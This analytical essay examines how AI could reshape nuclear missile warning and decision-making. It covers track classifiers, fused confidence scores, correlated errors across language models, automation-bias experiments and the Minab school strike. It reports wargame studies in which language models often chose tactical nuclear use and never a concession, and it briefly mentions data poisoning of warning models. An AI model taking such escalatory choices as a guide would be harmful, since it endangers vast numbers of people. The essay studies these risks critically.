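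In August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice, including the missile's class, launch window, launch area and planned trajectory. China's disarmament ambassador rejected the statement (Gokce, 2026, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*). To recognise a test, a warning crew probably needs the missing details more than the extra hours. Two hours is long enough to alert the crew if the message reaches them quickly, but they can't match a missile to a notice that doesn't describe its path.

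Military contacts between Washington and Beijing have also stopped when political relations worsened. China suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In November 2023, the two countries agreed to reopen it but then rarely used it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

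Sputnik's *Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at their September 2026 summit that their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The two leaders also agreed on a separate channel for AI incidents. Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. UA.News calls this the working group's first meeting, while Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) calls it the fourth. The Pentagon announced no specific agreement from the talks.

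## What changes when AI produces the evidence

Officers dismissed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they could compare one set of readings with another. AI can sort, combine or describe the readings before anyone sees them, which changes what officers can compare. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, says the rule-based AI already in use combines data from several command centres for early warning. According to Salem's *STRATCOM*, Admiral Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said in August 2026 that the Pentagon was integrating AI while it modernised NC3. A month later the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that this was happening without the safety frameworks needed to manage the consequences.

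Trained models could take over three kinds of work between the sensors and the president.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | What a person has to check | What the person may no longer see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sensor tracks | The speed, altitude and other features of each detected object | A label such as "probably not a missile", or a shorter list of tracks | Whether the software rejected a real missile | The rejected tracks |
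| Fusing sources into one score | Satellite and radar data, images, intelligence reports | An alert with a confidence score | How many separate sources support the alert, and whether one fault could affect them all | Which source the confidence came from |
| Summarising the situation or drafting options | Reports, messages and alerts, some of them from other software | A short text or a ranked list of options | Whether each statement has a source, and what is missing | Doubtful or conflicting reports, and options that are not on the list |

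### Classifying sensor tracks

A track is a series of detections that a computer has joined into the path of one object. Space Force personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*. That implies about five real events a month. Hayes reports more missiles than that in a single quiet shift at Buckley, so the two sources probably count different things.

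The Space Force paid for software that learns from past tracks to identify false ones. In a test on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it could have removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real event. Based on the monthly figures, operators would have about 45 tracks a day to consider instead of about 215. They would still see 240 false tracks for every real one.

The software's perfect record on real events is stronger evidence the more real events the test contained, but Sodders does not give the number. If the test had the same proportion of real events as daily operations, it contained only about 83. Software that discarded none of 83 could still be discarding up to 3.5 per cent of real missiles, at 95 per cent confidence. With 10,000 real events, the limit would be 0.03 per cent. None of the real events can have come from a nuclear attack on North America, because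 there has never been one.

Accounts differ on what happens to the tracks that the software rejects. Sodders describes a reduction in the false events that operators see. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which is developing the software, told C4ISRNET that the software would still show doubtful tracks to the operator, who would make the decision. Operators can correct a wrong rejection only if they see the track. Stengel also said that developers must add new foreign weapons to the training data. Until they do, the software might mistake a new kind of missile for a false track.

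A filter that works only on satellite data leaves the radars as a separate check, but it can still affect data from several satellites at once. In September 2025 a warning squadron at Buckley accepted part of a new ground system, which Space Operations Command expects to support both the existing infrared satellites and newer ones in several orbits. Comparing data from two satellites at different angles can reveal that a reflection caused a false detection in one of them, but a fault in their shared software could put the same false track into both sets of data.

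### Fusing sources into one score

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the system would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. It would look for patterns that human analysts might miss and produce "confidence-scored alerts". It should deliver results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two.

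Peck presents the project as an aid to missile defence, where crews have to decide quickly whether to use a scarce interceptor and a false alert might waste one. But Saltini and colleagues point out that many American systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions, so an alert designed for missile defence could also reach people who advise the president.

The solicitation doesn't specify how much people would do. The alerts could support an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or an automated workflow, and the software would also send results directly to other machines. An analyst in the loop could check the data before releasing an alert. A supervisor on the loop would have to notice a problem and intervene in time. In an automated workflow, the first person to learn of an alert might have no access to the sensor readings. The computer's five-second limit includes no time for a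 person to check the result. The software also has to handle bursts of up to five gigabytes, far more than anyone could inspect during an alarm.

Including intelligence reports may also lead people to count the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, one alarm during a crisis meant a 50 per cent chance of attack. Suppose the software reports that figure, having already allowed for the tension between the two countries. An officer who doesn't know this might raise the odds a hundredfold because of the same tension. The estimate would then become 99 per cent with no new evidence.

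### When two confirmations are really one

The greatest danger arises if one model processes both the satellite and the radar data. With independent sensors, two alarms in calm times made an attack 91 per cent likely. Suppose instead that half of the first sensor's false alarms are accompanied by a false alarm from the second, because the same model interprets both. The second alarm then only doubles the odds of an attack, raising the probability from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. In a crisis, two alarms would mean a 66 per cent chance of attack instead of 99.9 per cent, but the officers would see two confirmations on their screens in either case.

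The figure of one half is invented, and no public data show the real one. But a shared model could create shared errors that dual phenomenology does not protect against. A fault in a clock or a map could affect the model's reading of both sensors. The model might treat a faint radar echo as a missile because a satellite has reported heat nearby, so that the radar result partly repeats the satellite's. Or a software update could introduce the same mistake into both readings.

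A shared model could also hide a real attack. If two sensors each detect 99 per cent of attacks independently, both miss only 1 in 10,000. But if one model filters the data from both sensors and wrongly discards 1 per cent of real attacks, whatever the sensors detect, about 1 in 100 will go unreported.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that in the false alarm of November 1979, an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the test data for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains everything a real attack would produce. This depends on where the AI gets its data. Software that received only NORAD's processed data would have received nothing to suggest a false alarm. Software also connected to the direct sensor lines could have found that they contradicted the processed data,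 perhaps sooner than the officers did. If an exercise ever put simulated data into the direct lines too, only someone who knew about the exercise could recognise the data as simulated.

The same article describes a hypothetical automated chain from the sensors to a high-confidence recommendation. The leader would technically still be part of the decision but would have nothing else by which to judge the recommendation. Engineers might not be able to help, because usually nobody can tell why an advanced model produced a given output by examining the millions of numbers inside it.

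Predictions of a launch are even harder to confirm. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes growing military use of AI to predict launches so that forces can prevent them. A missile still on the ground has no hot plume and no radar track, so dual phenomenology cannot confirm such a warning. If a state destroys the missile before launch, it may never learn whether the prediction was right.

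### Unfamiliar events and false inputs

A confidence score is well calibrated if events with a score of 90 per cent turn out to be real 90 per cent of the time. Calibration depends on how common real events were in the training data. If developers train a classifier on equal numbers of real and false tracks, so that it has enough real ones to learn from, a score of 90 per cent means that the evidence is nine times as likely to appear with a real missile as with a false track. In daily operations, with 1,200 false tracks for every real one, a track with that score would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being real. Developers can correct for this for ordinary launches, because they know roughly how often those occur, but they cannot do so with any confidence for a nuclear attack.

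AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that there is no training data for nuclear war. Developers could train a model on simulated attacks, but it would then learn what the simulation's designers expected an attack to look like, and a real enemy might do something else. An exercise could resemble the training data very closely, so the model might give an exercise a higher score than a real attack.

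An enemy could also try to manipulate a model's data. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried about data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the examples a model learns from. An attacker might also alter the data a working model receives, to create a false alarm or conceal a real launch. The attacker has to produce consistent errors in satellite and radar data when people interpret them separately, but has a single target if one model interprets both. Correll has called for protecting the integrity of the information behind operational decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

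Forged audio and video can change how likely an attack seems before any sensor reports one, though they cannot put a missile on a radar screen. Dumbacher, in Foreign Affairs, recalls a 2022 forgery in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and a 2023 forgery in which Vladimir Putin appeared to announce full mobilisation. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and shared them. A leader who believed a forgery would give too much weight to the next false alarm. A system that combined video with sensor data might factor the forgery into its score, and the leader would never see the video.

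### Summaries and draft options

Language models could influence a decision without being connected to the warning system, and this kind of indirect influence worries Shanahan. If two intelligence offices use the same model to summarise the same doubtful report, and both summaries leave out the doubt, a third office could mistake them for two independent sources that agree.

One reported incident may show how a mistaken summary can start a military operation. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) called it a real doomsday scenario that the technology world was ignoring. According to the most detailed account, RadarOnline's *AI Military Mishap Fuels Fears of Accidental Global Conflict* (2026), an AI chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship bound for Iran as weapon components. American forces prepared to board and destroy the ship, and fighter jets took off before a computer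 specialist noticed the error. RadarOnline is a tabloid that relies on unnamed sources here, so the details may be wrong. The account does not involve nuclear forces, but a clash between American and Chinese forces could have made any later missile warning seem more credible.

Saltini and colleagues expect AI to recommend courses of action within moments and to keep revising target lists as new information arrives. Lawyers review today's options in advance, but they would have no time to review one that software composed during an attack. A president who chose such an option would have to trust the software's estimates of what it would destroy, how many civilians it would kill and how the enemy would see it. The president also couldn't tell whether the software had considered and rejected a more cautious option, or had never produced one.

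### Different models make the same mistakes

A second language model used to check the first may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. In another set of answers, from 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying better models from several suppliers may therefore provide less independence than it seems to.

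The problem also appears in forecasting, which is closer to assessing a threat. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that *n* forecasters with correlation *r* are worth:

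*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

By this formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. All three models also overestimated the probability of events by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. An adviser with the same tendency would add to false alarms about missile attacks.

Using more copies of one model helps little. In the experiments in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together they were slightly less accurate than one copy alone. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if every pair of models has the same correlation, adding more models does not necessarily reduce the risk of error to zero.

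More recent tests found the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, compared with about 90 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98 per cent of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

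These studies used legal questions and forecasts, so they are stronger evidence about AI summaries and threat assessments than about sorting tracks from infrared and radar signals. Two small classifiers that separate teams train on data from different sensors may be much more independent than two language models that have learned from much the same text.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

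Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Each model first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention.

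In 95 per cent of the games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising alert levels or making threats. AI Frontiers describes this as models reaching for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time, which is misleading because signalling is different from using nuclear weapons. The models did also use tactical nuclear weapons often, Claude in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full strategic nuclear war was rare, and Gemini was the only model to choose it, once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule that simulated accidents replaced its already extreme choice with the most extreme one.

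No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Deadlines also seemed to matter. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and all of its games with one. This is worrying for missile warning, where there is always a deadline. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects.

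In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked simpler questions many more times. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

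| Result in the escalation scenarios | Figure |
|---|---|
| Responses that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use | 8% for the lowest model, 23% for the highest |
| Responses that chose nuclear use | Under 2% for every model |
| Prompts on which a model gave the same answer all five times | 43% on average, from 25% to 72% |
| Prompts on which a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others | 24% on average, from 13% to 42% |
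| Nuclear threat or use when advising North Korea | 31% |
| Nuclear threat or use when advising the United States | 10% |

The instability matters more for verification than the average level of aggression. An officer who asks once and receives a recommendation for a nuclear threat cannot know whether the model would answer differently if asked again. Asking several times would reveal this, but it would not correct a tendency that all the answers share. Consistent advice is not necessarily safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

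The two studies differ on how readily models choose to use nuclear weapons, probably because they set different tasks. Payne's models played to win over many turns against an opponent that was also escalating, while the models in the benchmark gave one recommendation at a time.

Neither study shows what would happen in a real command centre. Payne's models acted as leaders, a role no government is known to plan for them. The benchmark's models could not ask for more information, consult an ally or contact the other side, although adding a "none of the above" option changed few recommendations substantially. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and they note that some differences between countries may reflect real strategy rather than bias. They tested only in English, and an earlier study found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less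 often when reasoning in Japanese. Both studies' results apply only to the versions tested, and companies have since released newer models.

AI Frontiers objects more broadly that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand a nuclear decision to a machine or follow its advice when they disagree. Of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none concerned nuclear decisions. This is good evidence that China is not openly buying a machine to decide on launches. It is weaker evidence against AI influencing earlier stages, since a confident leader can still base a decision on a summary that a model wrote.

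### What AI could improve

The case for AI is strongest where there are many examples with known answers. This is true of false tracks, since satellites produce thousands of them a month, and of faulty equipment. Agahi suggests that AI could detect malfunctions by looking for unusual patterns in sensor readings. Engineers can confirm the diagnosis when they repair the equipment, so they can measure how often the software is right. Ordinary software can do some of this, as NORAD's check on its outgoing messages showed after 1980. A trained model would be more useful for faults that nobody had thought to write a rule for.

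AI could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, as Agahi proposes. The warning system has long made such comparisons, but a trained model might handle a partial or noisy signal better. Saltini and colleagues expect combining sensors with AI to reduce false positives and help distinguish warheads from decoys. The value of this combination for dual phenomenology would depend on whether officers could still see what each sensor had detected.

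The other main benefit of AI is saving time. With the times Barrett and colleagues used, about 40 per cent of false alarms that looked like submarine attacks would still be unresolved when time ran out. If AI halved the average time officers need to resolve an alarm, the share would fall to 16 per cent. For false alarms that looked like ICBM attacks, the share is only 0.3 per cent even without AI.

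AI cannot speed up every step. In Blair's timeline, warning teams report about three minutes after the satellite detects a launch. If software cut that to a few seconds, the president might have ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. But radar would not confirm the launch any sooner, so all the extra time would come before that confirmation. A president who used the extra time to decide earlier would have less evidence.

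Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared this might happen, because faster analysis encourages faster decisions. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI can overwhelm decision-makers with information and speed up escalation. The workshop report also notes other ways to gain time, which may be less risky. For example, giving up the option of launching silo missiles before they are hit would gain far more than three minutes.

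Language models may be more useful before a crisis than during one. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use them to understand how conflicts might escalate. Planners with weeks to work can discard bad suggestions and investigate surprising ones. Unstable answers do less harm then, because planners want a range of possibilities rather than one recommendation.

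### An adviser that looks for false alarms

Most proposals would use AI to detect attacks or assess them faster. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) instead proposes an algorithm that would produce arguments that no attack is under way. It would learn from past false alerts and quickly compare new alerts with them. Sankaran thinks that further gains in speed would be small because the warning system is already fast, and that leaders need help resisting the fear of an attack.

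Such an adviser could check whether a test was due, whether a sensor had recently failed, whether the missiles followed a plausible plan of attack, and whether the direct sensor data matched the display. Officers already make these checks, but software could make them all within seconds, unaffected by fear. It could also remind officers of an explanation they had forgotten under stress.

Suppose the adviser recognises 80 per cent of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5 per cent of real attacks, and its errors are independent of sensor errors. After two independent alarms in calm times, the chance of an attack is 91 per cent. It would fall to 38 per cent if the adviser judged the alarm false, and rise to 98 per cent if the adviser found nothing wrong. An adviser that missed a false alarm would therefore make it more convincing, as an unanswered call to the other side would. If the adviser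 relied on the same fused data as the original alert, it might share the same error, so its finding nothing wrong should count for very little.

Training the adviser would be difficult. It could learn from many false tracks, but very few false alarms have been serious enough to involve senior officers, and the next one may have a new cause. A model that called every warning false would be right every time on the historical record, as would an officer who never believed one.

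One of Sankaran's examples shows that more information doesn't always favour restraint. In 1983 Leonard Perroots, an American general, recommended against raising readiness during a NATO exercise, although some Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert. The official review that Sankaran quotes says that Perroots made the recommendation "in ignorance" and calls it fortunate, though Sankaran treats it as sound human judgement. An AI system that had explained the Soviet alert to Perroots might have led him to recommend raising readiness.

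## How well people check a machine's answer

A person in the loop protects against an AI system's mistakes only by noticing them. Automation bias makes this less likely. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Psychologists call wrongly accepting an output a commission error, as when an officer passes on a false alert because software gave it a high score. Missing something the machine didn't flag is an omission error, as when an officer overlooks a launch because software filtered out the track. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when they have good evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

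### Two people and one machine

Much of the early evidence comes from simulated flights. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept an aircraft on course while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. These students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the gauges or map on the same screen contradicted them. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 out of 100 against 84.

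In a second experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a partner would help. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure, and the researchers concluded that both were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

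The average participant missed 31 per cent of the unannounced events. If two people had each missed that share independently, both would have missed only about 10 per cent, or 0.6 of the six events. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected an improvement that large, though it might not have detected a small one. The design may explain part of the result, because only the "pilot" could press the buttons and the "co-pilot" had to solve multiplication problems while monitoring. A second officer in a command post would probably have other work too.

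These crews were students. NASA ran a parallel experiment with pairs of professional pilots, who also showed automation bias, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

A person who checks a machine's work may look at all of it but pay too little attention to notice errors. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek and colleagues, 2023), 42 students searched images of 320 circuit boards for defects. One group worked alone. The other believed a robot had already inspected the boards and marked the defects. The marks were complete for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter five defects had no mark. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.30 of these five, while those working alone found 4.23, a modest effect (*r* = 0.29). Both groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same area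 of each image. The researchers suspect that students who followed the robot thought less about what they were looking at.

This evidence is fairly weak, because the difference would not be statistically significant on a test that allowed for an effect in either direction. A human check could also still be useful. The robot's marks covered 91 of the 96 defects. If people found 66 per cent of the other five, as they did here, robot and person together would miss under 2 per cent of all defects, whereas people working alone missed about 20 per cent. If people checking the robot's work had searched as well as those working alone, the combination would have missed less than half as many.

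Cymek and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which two people checked chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who saw that the first made almost no mistakes checked less often over time and missed more than people who checked alone. Sagan warned of the same effect among guards. But in the *Idle Minds* experiments, the effect of an AI teammate on people's effort varied with the conditions.

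### Who trusts the machine too much?

Knowing a little about AI may make people rely on it more than knowing nothing. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then usually saw a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

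Among those who saw an AI recommendation, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Harder rounds, which gave people less time and hid a feature of the aircraft, raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points.

These percentages measure reliance rather than over-reliance, because they include people who switched to a right answer as well as those who switched to a wrong one. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they were poor at telling the aircraft apart. In practice rounds without time pressure, they got an average of 2.65 out of five right, hardly better than guessing.

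In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They compared only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the AI's advice was wrong, the chance of following it, estimated with a statistical model, was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

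Military education may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show that it does. Cadets were better at the task to begin with, identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft, while civilians identified 52 per cent. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. They could not adjust for the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common.

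The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds. That figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The comparison includes about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so the "rejections" seem to include people who had been right from the start and had no reason to switch.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The researchers treat this as a sign of sensible trust, which it often would be in real life, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. An officer who relies on a similar assurance about warning software depends on how well someone else tested it.

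Crews may also check a very reliable system less than the cadets checked this one. About half of the AI's recommendations in these experiments were wrong, and participants had little reason to think it infallible. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people showed more automation bias with consistently highly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Warning software that was right 999 times in 1,000 would give its users far less practice at questioning it.

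Experts also make commission errors, in which they follow a machine's wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had a time limit for half of the images in each session. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases they abandoned a correct judgement because of the AI's wrong estimate. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11 per cent.

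Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own, and somewhat more when short of time. More experienced experts relied on it less. AI could also shift a commander's judgment of a missile warning by degree, for example from low to medium confidence because a score on the screen was high.

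### When the team does worse than its better member

Keeping a person in charge of an AI system does not guarantee better decisions than either would make alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, did the same for generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of studies. Both papers report Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive figure means that people working with AI did better.

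| Comparison | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Results in the 2024 analysis varied widely around the average, depending on the task and on whether the person or the AI was better at it. Teams did worse than their better member when choosing among fixed options (−0.27), but not when creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19, which could be chance). When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (+0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

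One experiment in the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues tested people on two tasks, using the same interface and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on both. People identified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly on their own and 90 per cent with the AI's help. They recognised fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time on their own and 69 per cent with help, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

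*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. The problem might have been fading as AI improved. The 2026 update is evidence against this, but its figure comparing teams with their better member rests on only 171 of 1,955 comparisons, and results varied greatly between experiments. AI agents also found the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers hand-checked only small samples of that work.

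Human review may still be worthwhile in missile warning even if it lowers average accuracy, because some errors matter far more than others. Suppose software reports 1,010 launches, of which 10 are false alarms. A reviewer catches five of the false alarms but wrongly dismisses 30 of the 1,000 real launches. The reviewer has raised the total number of errors from 10 to 35 but halved the number of false alarms that get through. Whether this is an improvement depends on the consequences of each kind of error, which the experiments did not measure.

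### Playing the president

The closest experimental evidence on nuclear decisions comes from The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation by the political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt. According to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, an account by Kütt's institute, IFSH in Hamburg, the participant plays an American president who learns that nuclear missiles are on their way. The president has 15 minutes to respond, about twice as long as in Blair's timeline, and can choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people.

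Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which took part in the project. The researchers say their results cast doubt on how rationally any president would weigh costs and consequences when facing an incoming strike. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) provides transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards, so others can test that conclusion.

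The participants in the simulation had to choose a response, not check an AI system's output, and none of them was a president, but the simulation is still relevant to verification. A leader who struggles to compare strikes that would kill millions will probably have little attention left for how software arrived at its confidence score, so people with a narrower task have to check that earlier.

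### People formally in charge: Patriot and Minab

Procedures can weaken a human check before the operator starts work. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft in two separate incidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faults in the system's automatic tracking and its means of telling friend from enemy. People also made mistakes, and established practice favoured the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues point out, about AI generally, that the error may lie with commanders who told operators to trust the machine more than its accuracy justified, so a crew that follows such a practice isn't necessarily showing automation bias.

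People have also died because operators rejected a machine's correct answer. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The most recent case is the 28 February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, on the first day of the American war with Iran. Reported death tolls range from about 120 to 157. Weapons analysts identified fragments as parts of an American Tomahawk missile. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes press reports in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and the targeting data out of date. The Associated Press (2026) found no final official accounting more than 120 days after the strike. The Pentagon has not published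 its investigation, and as of late October AI's role remained unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Most of what is known about the inquiry's findings therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises their account. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. An analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility. Planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven and combines intelligence to help select targets. The reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided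 to attack the school.

The officials also described human review as weak. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, some staff expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. The company later added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

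Three sources told CNN, however, that the targeting platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Dismissing those warnings would mean that staff relied on the software too little, whereas assuming the data were sound because it gave no warning would be an omission error. Different people could have made each mistake, and only the full inquiry could establish what happened.

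The accounts do agree that people reviewed targets using an outdated record. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that reviewers would have checked targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but that they had little reason to doubt this target without comparing old and new satellite pictures. More reviewers using the same database would have helped little, but a separate source could have exposed the error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to compare targets with public maps automatically and send any discrepancies to a person.

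### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's can reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which is mainly about how language models treat evidence from other software, cites research in which this helped. But every participant in the aircraft experiments answered first, and some still switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Some of the pathology experts did the same, although they had made their own estimates two weeks earlier.

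It would be worth recording a warning officer's judgement before the software's score appears, even if the officer later changed it, because others on the assessment conference could then see any initial doubt about the alert. But the officer would need sensor data that the software had not already filtered or combined, and time to examine it. If a submarine-launched missile were a few minutes away, there might not be enough time.

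Separate checkers are promising mainly because the alternatives have done badly. In Skitka's experiment, both crew members watched the same display, and in Cymek's, the students could see the robot's marks. Neither experiment tested two people who worked from different data without knowing each other's answer. The closest evidence comes from the 2026 meta-analysis, in which teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, and that experiments with divided work may differ from the others in other ways. In missile warning, software might compare a satellite signal with past launches while an officer examined the radar track without seeing the software's result.

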